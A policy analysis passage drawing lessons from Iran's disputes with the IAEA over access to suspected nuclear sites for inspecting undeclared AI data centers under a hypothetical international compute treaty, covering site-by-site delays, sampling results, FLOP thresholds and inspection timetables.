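# Lessons from Iran's site-access disputes for inspecting suspected undeclared AI data centers

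## What a challenge inspection is and what it would look for

Since 2003, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, have argued over which places inspectors may enter, how soon, and on whose evidence. Several of those places were on military land, and Iran had never declared some of them. An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would lead to the same argument. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialized chips working together, so proposals for such a limit generally rely on counting chips and monitoring what they do. A government that wanted to cheat would put some of its chips in a building it had not declared, and another government would eventually ask to inspect it.

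A challenge inspection is the formal version of that request. It is a short-notice visit under a treaty to a declared or undeclared site that someone suspects of hiding a violation. The term comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which gives each member "the right to request an on-site challenge inspection of any facility or location" in another member's territory.

The nuclear system has no inspection called a "challenge inspection". The IAEA normally uses routine inspections, in which its staff visit places the state has declared, count the nuclear material there and check the seals and cameras. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that provides for these visits. The agreement also provides for special inspections, which allow the IAEA to seek extra information or access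 to additional places when routine access is not enough. The agency tried to use this power in North Korea in 1993, after other governments had given it intelligence about undeclared plutonium.

Complementary access comes from the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the basic safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board approved the model version of the protocol in 1997. Complementary access lets inspectors visit at short notice to look for nuclear material or nuclear work that the state has not declared. No treaty provides for a "transparency visit". The host admits inspectors voluntarily, and it can attach conditions or change its mind.

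The practical difference is that a rival government starts a challenge inspection, while the IAEA itself starts a special inspection or asks for complementary access, even when a government's intelligence prompted it to act. Iran's disputes were mostly about complementary access and voluntary visits, so they did not directly test challenge inspections. They are still among the longest records of the underlying problem, in which inspectors want to enter a building and the host has reasons, good or bad, to keep them out.

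### What is inside an AI data center

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The most important hardware is the chip. Most of these chips are graphics processors from the American company NVIDIA, though Google and Amazon design their own. The usual unit of computing capacity is the "H100-equivalent", the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so a hall may hold fewer chips than its capacity in H100-equivalents.

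Servers often hold eight chips each, so 10,000 H100s would fill 1,250 of them. A fast network connects the chips because they must constantly exchange results when training a model together. Running a finished model requires much less traffic between chips. The site also needs a substation and cabling to bring in power, and cooling equipment to remove the heat that nearly all of that power becomes. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to the power the computing equipment draws.

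### Why an agreement would need to find the undeclared ones

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a complete draft treaty. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that AI far smarter than people would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Each party would also have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at that limit, so adding a third in the same building would mean declaring the cluster.

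Under that text, an undeclared data center is itself a violation. Inspectors would have to show only that the chips were there and that the host had left them off its register, not that anyone had trained a forbidden model there. Nuclear safeguards treat undeclared material in much the same way.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing is used as its owner claims, and checking that no large undeclared computing exists. The second task includes looking for hidden data centers. Without it, a government could confirm only that its rival's declared data centers comply with the agreement.

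Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even if old chips soon become a small share of the world's stock, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored. That seems right for a ceiling as low as theirs, but the argument is weaker for a high one, where a few thousand ageing chips would take years to matter. They also doubt that monitoring built into the chips could replace physical visits for now, since the owner of a hidden chip can decline to install the monitoring software and nobody would know where to go to check. Washington and Beijing would also each assume that the other was hiding chips.

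The draft also uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. If that pace continued, a hall too small to worry about at signing would be a concern two or three years later, which is one reason the draft also restricts research. None of this establishes that a FLOP ceiling is the right rule. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate question, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses.

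The proposals give inspections different weight. The draft treaty copies the challenge mechanism from the Chemical Weapons Convention and would open a suspected site within 24 hours, once a council that starts with the United States and China has agreed to the visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data center inspections as one of ten methods, in the group that works only if the suspected country grants access. Baker and colleagues described six "layers" of verification, among them security features in chips, sensors in data centers, whistleblowers and national intelligence. None of the six is a visit to a suspected building, although a tip from a whistleblower or a spy would usually be a reason to request one.

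### No such right exists yet

No agreement in force gives a government or an international body the right to inspect a suspected AI data center in another country, and as of early December 2026 no such agreement looks close.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed on much smaller things than challenge inspections. In September their presidents settled on a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. In November they agreed that a person should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No inspector could check that promise by walking through a building. President Trump left little room for a larger agreement when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist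 regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported.

Washington has an accord with the leading American AI companies that uses some of the language of verification. Its milestones, set out in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), call for each company to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. An auditor chosen and paid by the company is very different from an inspector sent by a rival state. A French-led declaration joined by Canada, Japan and others promises shared information and early warning of serious incidents, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes it as non-binding.

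The nearest thing to official interest came in September 2026, when leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). People outside government continue to propose ideas. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist.

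### The example site

Suppose such an agreement existed, and one party suspected another of running an undeclared hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 megawatts (MW), on a military base. We will call this hypothetical facility the example site.

The hall's size is deliberate, because a rival might plausibly notice a hall this large and still be unable to prove its suspicions. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are less sure about smaller ones. The military base makes the request for access especially awkward. Armed forces also run large computers for work unrelated to AI, so the draft treaty offers sensitive facilities less intrusive monitoring methods, but they must still declare their AI chips.

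A determined state could also equip the hall. At the 2025 price in the draft, roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost a little over $300 million. The draft also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The range is very wide, but even the lower end would fill the example site ten times over.

The power figure also holds up. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them alone draw 7 MW. Scaling down Epoch AI's figures for a large modern site gives about 8.5 MW for all the computing equipment, and overhead brings the total to between 10 and 13 MW.

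What could the hall do? Chips never reach their rated speed in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. Assume that they manage 40 percent of it, a share known as utilization:

10,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

In a hundred days, the hall performs about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It passes the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.9 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the example site would match in under 12 days. Wasil and colleagues gave roughly 10²⁵ FLOP for the most powerful systems of 2024, which the site would reach in about a month.

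The draft's own table lists a shorter time, 1.2 days for 10,000 chips. The whole difference comes from the table's assumptions of 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format in which an H100 works twice as fast.

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40% utilization) | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues (8-bit, 50% utilization) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
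| 10,000 (example site) | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 12 |
| 100 | 293 | 117 |
| 16 (the draft's limit for undeclared clusters) | 1,829 | 731 |

The ceiling affects how long a site would need to break the rule far more than the number format does. If negotiators settled on 10²⁶ FLOP, the example site would need about 293 days, and a month-long dispute over access would hurt the inspecting side much less. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the site would need only about three days, so the run could finish before anyone answered the first diplomatic note. No government has agreed to any figure, so any claim about how fast inspectors would have to move assumes a ceiling.

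The example site is tiny by the standards of 2026. The largest AI data center by computing capacity in Epoch AI's records for late November is Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 111 times the example site's capacity. The largest by power is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing equipment draws 1,037 MW. The 96 sites Epoch AI covers average about 157 MW each, some eighteen times the computing load of the example site. If all of Colossus 2 were used for a single training run, at the same 40 percent, the run would pass the draft's ceiling in under 40 minutes. The example site is easy to overlook beside Colossus 2, but a training run there could still break the draft treaty's central rule within a week.

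Applying a lesson from Iran to such a hall requires asking what Iran's case showed and whether the reason the lesson held there also holds for compute, meaning the chips and the calculations they perform. The second question is harder. A lesson that depends on how uranium dust behaves may not apply to a room full of servers, but one that depends on how a government treats foreign inspectors at the gate of a military base probably does.

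## What happened at Iran's disputed sites, 2003 to 2022

Iran's dispute with the IAEA over access centered on six places: the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, a research compound at Lavisan-Shian, a building on the Parchin military base, a warehouse at Turquzabad, and two sites called Marivan and Varamin. Most of the record comes from the agency's reports to its board of governors, the member states that supervise its work. The reports give the agency's account and include Iran's explanations, but Iran rejects many of the agency's conclusions.

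The agency relied on environmental sampling at all six sites. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil and plants, and laboratories search the samples for microscopic particles of uranium. Work with uranium scatters these particles, which are hard to remove completely. Uranium also occurs naturally in soil, so the agency looks for "anthropogenic" particles, meaning ones that human processing has changed.

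The agency's right to request access changed over the years. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). During those periods, inspectors could request complementary access. They needed other grounds for requesting access in early 2003 and throughout the long dispute over Parchin.

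### Kalaye Electric

In February 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, visited two uranium enrichment plants under construction at Natanz, Iran. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and Iran planned to do it with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. That month his deputy raised published claims that the Kalaye Electric Company had enriched uranium at its workshop in Tehran. Iran admitted the workshop had made centrifuge parts. It denied ever testing centrifuges with nuclear material, there or anywhere else, and said it had relied on simulations, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) recorded that June.

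A factory for centrifuge parts is not a nuclear facility under the safeguards agreement, so Iran had no duty to declare it. The agency asked to visit and take samples anyway, citing Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran refused at first, then opened part of the workshop in March and all of it in May. It still did not allow sampling, so inspectors could not test the claim that had brought them there.

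Iran refused sampling again in July and allowed it during a mission of 9 to 12 August, about 170 days after the first request. The IAEA's August report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), describes considerable changes to the premises since the inspectors' first visit in March. Iran said it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory for non-destructive analysis, which examines materials without damaging them. The agency warned that the building work might make the sampling less accurate, and its board noted the same concern in a resolution adopted on 12 September (IAEA, 2003).

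The samples still contained particles of both low enriched and high enriched uranium, and neither matched anything in Iran's declared inventory. The agency discussed the results with Iran on 16 September. In a letter of 21 October, Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kg of imported gas that Iran had earlier claimed to have lost through leaking valves, according to the IAEA's November report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran was also under pressure from the board, which had set a deadline at the end of October for full cooperation.

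Iran told the agency that the enriched particles themselves had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad, and that it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2 percent. By November 2004 the IAEA (2004) judged that the sampling data tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for much of the contamination, though it had not excluded other explanations. The samples helped expose a false statement about testing, but anyone who had taken the highly enriched particles as proof that Iran was making bomb-grade uranium would probably have been wrong.

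### Lavisan-Shian

Iran had already cleared the Lavisan-Shian site when the agency asked to see it. The compound, in northeastern Tehran, had housed a Physics Research Centre founded in 1989. Iran said the center's purpose was to prepare for casualties from nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the Ministry of Defence. It gave the agency a list of eleven activities there but withheld the list of equipment, citing security.

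Between about the start of 2004 and March of that year, Iran dismantled the buildings, carted away the rubble and scraped the ground. It also removed much of the topsoil, according to Dawn's *Inspectors visit Iran's nuclear site* (2004). Iran Watch, a website that collects documents on Iran's weapons programs, hosts satellite images of the clearance.

The agency requested access on 22 June 2004 and inspectors arrived on 28 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). This six-day delay was the shortest at any of the six sites. (The agency's November report dates the request to the board meeting earlier in June, which would add a few days.) Iran also let inspectors take samples from two whole body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person, and from a trailer that had held one of them. A second trailer was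 still missing in November.

The soil and plant samples contained no evidence of nuclear material. The IAEA immediately cautioned that any such material would have been very difficult to find in the soil after the razing, and that with the buildings gone, inspectors could not verify what had happened inside them.

In October 2003 inspectors visited three locations at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran, to follow up published reports of enrichment. They saw no enrichment work, their samples showed no use of nuclear material, and the agency reported that it had found no nuclear-related activities there. Its samples from Lavisan-Shian also showed no use of nuclear material, but it could not reach the same conclusion about that site because the buildings had been demolished.

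Iran says it razed the site because of a dispute between the Ministry of Defence and the city of Tehran, which ended in an order to return the land to the city, and it supplied documents to support this. In a later comment on the agency's reports, which appears as Iran Watch's *Explanatory Note*, Iran points out that the agency found no contamination in 2004 and in August 2005 called Iran's information coherent and consistent with its explanation of the razing. This supports Iran's account of why the buildings were razed but doesn't show what they had been used for.

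The agency came back to the question fifteen years later, in 2019, when it had indications that someone in Iran had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003. It sent Iran questions and photographs that July, without yet knowing where the work had taken place, and received no answer. It later identified the location as Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) explained that by then the agency saw no value in another visit because of the "extensive sanitization and levelling" of the site. Sanitization means removing or covering evidence before inspectors arrive.

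Inspectors instead looked for the disc at a declared laboratory in Tehran, where Iran had made similar discs. They checked the stock there in September 2020 and again in November 2021, but could not find the disc or rule out that Iran had melted it down and recast it as part of its declared material. The IAEA nevertheless concluded that in 2003 Iran had drilled at least one of ten available discs, which together weighed about 10 kg, to produce metal flakes, and had chemically processed the flakes at least twice. The soil samples from 2004 did not contribute to this finding. Iran had declared none of this activity. The agency told Iran that it had no further questions about the site, though it still could not confirm where the disc was.

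### Parchin

The agency had been asking to visit Parchin, a large military complex southeast of Tehran, since at least October 2004. Inspectors went there in January and November 2005 and found no nuclear material in their samples. Neither visit included the building that later became the center of the dispute, because the agency did not yet suspect it.

The suspicion concerned a large steel cylinder. Information from member states, including satellite images, indicated that Iran had installed it at Parchin in 2000 and then put up a building around it. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), the cylinder matched the design of a chamber for containing the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosive. Such a chamber would suit hydrodynamic experiments, in which explosives compress a mock bomb core while fast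 instruments record whether it compresses evenly. The mock core can be made of a dense material other than uranium, so the test need not leave any uranium behind.

The agency first asked for access to this location in February 2012. It was already negotiating with Iran over how to settle all the open questions about possible weapons work, but ten rounds of talks ended in May 2013 without a result. The two sides did not agree on an arrangement for Parchin until July 2015, in a "road-map" signed the day Iran concluded its nuclear agreement with six powers (the JCPOA). The agency's director general and his deputy entered the building on 20 September 2015, about 1,300 days after the first request.

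Over those years, the agency saw the site change in commercial satellite images. Iran covered the main building with a shroud, replaced or refurbished its outer walls, and replaced part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five other buildings or structures, and scraped and landscaped a wide area around them. The agency was still reporting changes in August 2015, a month before the visit. In a statement quoted by Press TV (2015), an Iranian state broadcaster, Iran said construction at Parchin is "naturally and frequently conducted" because Parchin contains military, industrial and residential areas.

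Inside, the two officials saw no cylinder or associated equipment. They saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. Iranian staff took the 2015 samples. The agency reported that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had kept an unbroken record of who held them afterwards. The terms of the arrangement were confidential, but the Associated Press had published a draft a month earlier in *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015).

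Iran maintained that it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained none of the explosive compounds or precursors that long-term storage of such chemicals would have left. In October, Iran also challenged the agency's satellite evidence with its own aerial photograph. The agency then obtained new images from several sources, which supported the earlier indications of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000.

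The agency issued its final assessment on 2 December 2015. On Parchin it concluded that:

- The information available to it, including the sample results and satellite images, did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose.
- The cylinder was not in the main building on 20 September 2015.
- Iran's extensive activities at the location since February 2012 had "seriously undermined the Agency's ability to conduct effective verification".

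The samples also contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. In a footnote, the agency judged two particles too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material.

In its assessment, the agency objected to the effect of the renovation at Parchin, but it did not accuse Iran of renovating the building to destroy evidence. Nor did it establish what happened to the cylinder. It reached no conclusion on whether Iran had carried out hydrodynamic experiments there, though some accounts treat the missing cylinder as proof that Iran had, and others treat the near-empty samples as proof that it had not.

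The same document was more definite about Iran's wider program, for which the agency had other evidence. The agency judged that, before the end of 2003, Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. It also judged that Iran had modelled such a device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmentary. Iran denied both the coordinated program and the modelling.

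### Turquzabad

The next site was an undeclared warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. In September 2018 an allegation surfaced that Iran had stored nuclear material and equipment there. Satellite images suggest that some of the contents had already been removed by then. The agency observed items leaving the warehouse between mid-July and mid-August, and from early November it saw scraping and landscaping there.

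In January 2019 the agency asked whether Iran had stored nuclear material or carried out nuclear work at the location. Iran replied that it had no undeclared material or activity there. In February the agency asked for more detail about containers that had moved in and out since 2010 and others that Iran had dismantled in late 2018. Inspectors visited later that month under the Additional Protocol, at most 58 days after the agency's first question (the agency gives only the months). Iran allowed this visit quickly compared with the other cases, but the scraping had begun about three months before the visit.

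The samples contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Their composition suggested conversion, the chemical process that turns uranium concentrate into other compounds, including the gas that centrifuges use. Further analysis also found some low enriched and slightly depleted particles. The IAEA told Iran in September 2020 that these resembled particles it had traced years earlier to imported centrifuge parts. The resemblance is at least as consistent with old equipment having been stored at the site as with enrichment there.

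### Marivan and Varamin

In August 2019 the agency sent Iran questions about two more undeclared sites, with photographs and other documents. Iran did not answer. On 26 and 27 January 2020 the agency requested complementary access to both sites to take samples. Iran refused orally on 27 January and by letter the next day, on legal grounds that included the JCPOA.

Iran and the IAEA then disagreed over whether Iran had denied access. On 2 June Iran wrote that it was willing to satisfy the agency's requests but saw "legal ambiguities", and that its position on a "non-urgent issue" should not count as a denial. The IAEA replied that there were no ambiguities and reported to its board that Iran had denied access for more than four months. The two sides settled the matter in a joint statement on 26 August 2020. Inspectors visited one site in the last days of August and the other in September,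 after waiting at least 212 days for access to each.

Marivan, a site near Abadeh in central Iran, shares its name with a city in western Iran. The agency had earlier placed a 2003 explosives experiment in "the region of" Marivan, but its 2015 assessment corrected this to a location called Marivan, apparently the same one it asked to enter in 2020. One part of the site had two bunkers and an outdoor area for testing explosives. The agency suspected that Iran had tested protective shielding there in preparation for using neutron detectors, which would be useful in a nuclear weapons experiment.

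In July 2019, immediately after the agency gave Iran the sample results from Turquzabad, satellite images showed that someone had begun to demolish buildings in a second part of the site. The agency had also noticed that trucks at this site and Turquzabad in the summer of 2018 had similar features. The timing of the demolition looks suspicious, but Iran offered an ordinary explanation: a ministry had sold the property in 2019 to a private buyer, who knocked down the buildings to recover the metal.

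Sampling at Marivan found anthropogenic uranium particles, and the bunkers there also disappeared after the visit. Iran said the bunkers had been shelters for a bomb disposal unit and that it had demolished them after unknown people looted them. It told the agency that the second area had supported a mine run by a foreign organization until 1994 and was then abandoned, with no activity until 2018. Satellite images showed activity during that period. The foreign government told the agency that nothing in Iran's information connected the mining to the particles.

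Iran also called the agency's photographs of the bunkers fabricated, although they matched the satellite images and what inspectors had seen. Iran's remaining explanation for the uranium was sabotage by a third party, but it gave no evidence for this. The IAEA found its information consistent with explosive tests of shielding at the site, but considered the origin of the uranium particles unexplained.

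Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin much earlier, in 2004, and the agency also found scraping, landscaping and the removal of containers. Sixteen years later, inspectors still collected uranium particles produced by human activity there. Iran told the agency in March 2022 that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical, until 2004, and again suggested sabotage. The agency replied that neither the samples nor satellite images from 1999 to 2004 supported this. It assessed that Varamin had been an undeclared pilot plant that, from 1999 to 2003, milled uranium ore and converted it into uranium oxide, and possibly into other compounds on a laboratory scale. It also had indications, supported by the samples, that containers from Varamin had eventually gone to Turquzabad.

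That assessment fits poorly with the agency's 2015 statement that it had no indications of an undeclared nuclear fuel cycle beyond the activities Iran had already admitted. The 2015 statement accurately described what the agency had found, but it was a poor guide to what had existed, including the pilot plant, which had closed more than a decade earlier.

### What survived the alterations

The table lists the delays alongside the findings. Where the agency gives only a month, the delay is a range that covers every possible day. The count for Kalaye Electric starts with ElBaradei's visit on 21 and 22 February, when the agency probably requested access. For Turquzabad it starts with the agency's first question, because the agency gives no separate date for its access request.

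| Site | Request | Entry | Days between | Changes before sampling | What inspectors sampled | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | February 2003 | Part in March 2003, all in May; sampling 9–12 August | 7–38 to first entry; about 170 to sampling | Premises modified after March (seen on the ground, not by satellite) | Workshop | Low and high enriched uranium particles |
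| Lavisan-Shian | 22 June 2004 | 28 June 2004 | 6 | All buildings removed and ground scraped by about March 2004 | Soil, plants, two body counters, a trailer | No nuclear material in soil or plants; past use unverifiable |
| Parchin, other buildings | By October 2004 | January and November 2005 | More than 60 to first visit | Not at issue | Buildings and surroundings | No nuclear material |
| Parchin, main building | February 2012 | 20 September 2015 | 1,299–1,327 | Walls and roof altered, five structures demolished, ground scraped | Main building | No cylinder; no trace of stored explosives; two uranium particles, too few to interpret |
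| Turquzabad | January 2019 (first question) | February 2019 | 58 at most | Items removed in July–August 2018; ground scraped from November | Warehouse site | Many natural uranium particles, some enriched or depleted |
| Marivan | 26 or 27 January 2020 | August or September 2020 | 212–248 | Buildings demolished from July 2019 | Location-specific samples | Anthropogenic uranium particles |
| Varamin | 26 or 27 January 2020 | August or September 2020 | 212–248 | Most buildings demolished in 2004, ground scraped, containers removed | Location-specific samples | Anthropogenic uranium particles |

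Uranium particles survived alterations at Kalaye Electric, Turquzabad, Marivan and Varamin. At Lavisan-Shian and in the main building at Parchin, alterations prevented the agency from answering its question through sampling. The length of the wait does not explain the difference. Inspectors found nothing at Lavisan-Shian, where the delay was shortest, but found uranium particles at Varamin after waiting at least seven months. Iran had finished demolition at both sites before the agency asked to enter, so a faster response to the request would have made little difference.

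How thoroughly Iran cleared each site probably mattered, but that cannot be the whole explanation either, because Iran had also flattened and scraped most of Varamin. The kind of work done at each site seems at least as important. A pilot plant that mills ore and converts uranium handles loose powder for years and contaminates its surroundings. Drilling a metal disc involves far less material. A hydrodynamic experiment may involve no uranium at all, and the most important evidence at Parchin was a single large object that Iran could have moved at any time after 2003. The example site is more like Parchin in this respect, because inspectors would be looking for equipment that the host can unplug and drive away.

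Earlier observations helped inspectors even when they took samples late. They recognized the alterations at Kalaye Electric in August 2003 because they had walked through part of the workshop in March. At Parchin, the agency could report a dated list of changes from years of satellite images, though it could not recover whatever those changes had removed. Neither set of observations proved what had happened at the site before the observations began.

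Six cases are also too few to give a success rate. The agency chose these sites because it already suspected them, and the cases are not independent, since containers from Varamin appear to have ended up at Turquzabad. A fair count would also include Kolahdouz, where the suspicion was not confirmed.

Finding particles did not end the disputes, because the particles showed that processed uranium had been present but not necessarily who had brought it, why, or where the rest had gone. Iran eventually admitted the tests at Kalaye Electric, but it admitted nothing about the three sites that inspectors sampled in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that the agency was still asking Iran to explain those particles in September 2022, more than three and a half years after inspectors took the samples at Turquzabad.

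## Delay: what can leave a site before inspectors enter

Uranium particles remained at four of the Iranian sites after long waits and, in some places, demolition. AI servers leave no comparable trace. Once they are removed, inspectors may still find signs of what the hall held, but they cannot count the missing chips. Delay therefore probably matters more at a data center than it did at most of the Iranian sites.

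The wait before inspectors enter a site can have three parts. The first is notice, which a treaty grants so that the host can arrange escorts and safety briefings and put unrelated secrets out of sight. The second is procedure, the time the treaty allows for the two sides to argue over whether and how inspectors may enter. The third is stalling, which is any delay beyond what the treaty allows. Negotiators can shorten notice and procedure by changing the treaty's time limits, but stalling ends only when the host decides that keeping inspectors out is worse for it than letting them in.

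The three-and-a-half-year delay at Parchin was mostly stalling. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2025) lists places that Iran opened in the same period, under a framework it signed with the agency on 11 November 2013. Inspectors reached the heavy water plant at Arak 27 days after the signing and the Gchine uranium mine after 79 days. Iran had a legal argument about Parchin, since it was not applying the Additional Protocol in those years. But it had arranged the Arak visit in four weeks, so it did not need years to arrange one at Parchin. While the agency was pressing for entry, two senior diplomats claimed that Iran was in the final stages of cleaning up a suspect military site, according to an Associated Press item that Ynetnews carried.

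### Four clocks

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. Notice can fall to two hours when inspectors are already on a nuclear site for a routine or ad hoc inspection, or to check its design, and want to see another place there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The agency can give even less notice in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The 24-hour rule applies to a location that the state has never declared. An AI agreement that copied these rules would give the example site 24 hours, unless the host had hidden the hall on the grounds of a declared data center that inspectors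 were already visiting.

Those 24 hours are the minimum notice the agency may give. If the host refuses entry, the protocol sets no deadline by which it must let inspectors in. The host may also learn of the agency's interest much earlier. Under the protocol for European Union states without nuclear weapons, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement* (1998), the agency must let a state answer a question or explain an inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In Iran, the agency sent questions about Marivan and Varamin about five months before it asked to enter.

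**The JCPOA: up to 24 days.** The 2015 nuclear agreement added a procedure for disputes over undeclared locations. The agreement is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The IAEA tells Iran the basis for its concern and asks for an explanation. This step has no deadline.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, it requests access in writing and gives its reasons. The clock starts here.
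3. Iran and the agency have 14 days to agree on access or on some other way to settle the concern.
4. If they fail, the Joint Commission, a committee of all the participants in the agreement, has up to seven days to consult and advise on what Iran must do.
5. Iran has three more days to do it.

The commission had eight members: Iran, the six powers and the European Union. According to *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), each member had one vote, decisions on access disputes required either consensus or five votes, and there was no quorum. No member could therefore block a decision by staying away. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five votes, enough to outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, the other four needed a vote from Iran, Russia or China.

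**The Chemical Weapons Convention: about five days.** The timetable for a challenge inspection is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The host learns which site inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they land. After that, the main deadlines count from the landing:

- Within 24 hours, the host accepts the perimeter that the other government has drawn around the site, or proposes a larger one.
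- Within 36 hours, the host brings the team to the perimeter.
- For up to 72 hours after that, the two sides can go on negotiating over the perimeter. If they still disagree, the host's version stands.
- Within 108 hours, the host provides access inside the perimeter originally requested.

The 12 hours of notice bring the total to 120 hours, or five days, and more if the team takes longer than 12 hours to arrive.

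Most declared chemical facilities have to open much sooner. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of the team's landing, and the briefing before entry can last at most three hours. The convention therefore allows the most time at the places its members know least about. This may have been a sensible concession to get governments to accept inspections anywhere at all, but it is a poor fit for hidden chips. The measures the convention lets a host take to protect unrelated secrets are also a poor fit, because they include covering computers and logging them off. Computers are incidental to inspecting a chemical plant, but inspectors would be at the example site to count them.

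The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the host to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. Unlike the 24 hours in the Additional Protocol, this is a deadline for the host. Declared facilities must also be accessible to inspectors, for example by ensuring that a team could reach any chip cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. That assurance doesn't cover undeclared data centers, and travel to a remote base could use up much of the 24 hours.

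The draft could also give the host an earlier warning. Before asking for an inspection, a government may formally raise a concern, which the host has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to clarify. If the government takes this optional step, the host may have five or more days to prepare before the 24-hour clock starts. The draft also requires both the inspected and the requesting party to approve the inspectors. It relies on lists of approved inspectors to avoid an argument about names on the day, which would work only if the host could not withdraw its approval at the last minute.

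### The 2015 argument over the 24 days

The 24-day limit was one of the most disputed parts of the JCPOA in the United States. Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist who was then energy secretary, defended it mainly on technical grounds. Work with uranium leaves traces, and he was confident that Iran could not reliably remove them in 24 days. The Kalaye Electric case supported his argument, because samples taken there still contained enriched uranium particles after a delay of about 170 days and a renovation.

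His side also had a good argument that the 24-day limit was better than the alternative. Inspectors could still enter within a day or so if Iran agreed. The 24 days applied when it did not, and such disputes had previously had no deadline, as Parchin had shown. Under the voting rule, neither Iran nor its friends on the commission could block a decision. Satellites could watch the site in the meantime, and a sudden demolition would itself be informative.

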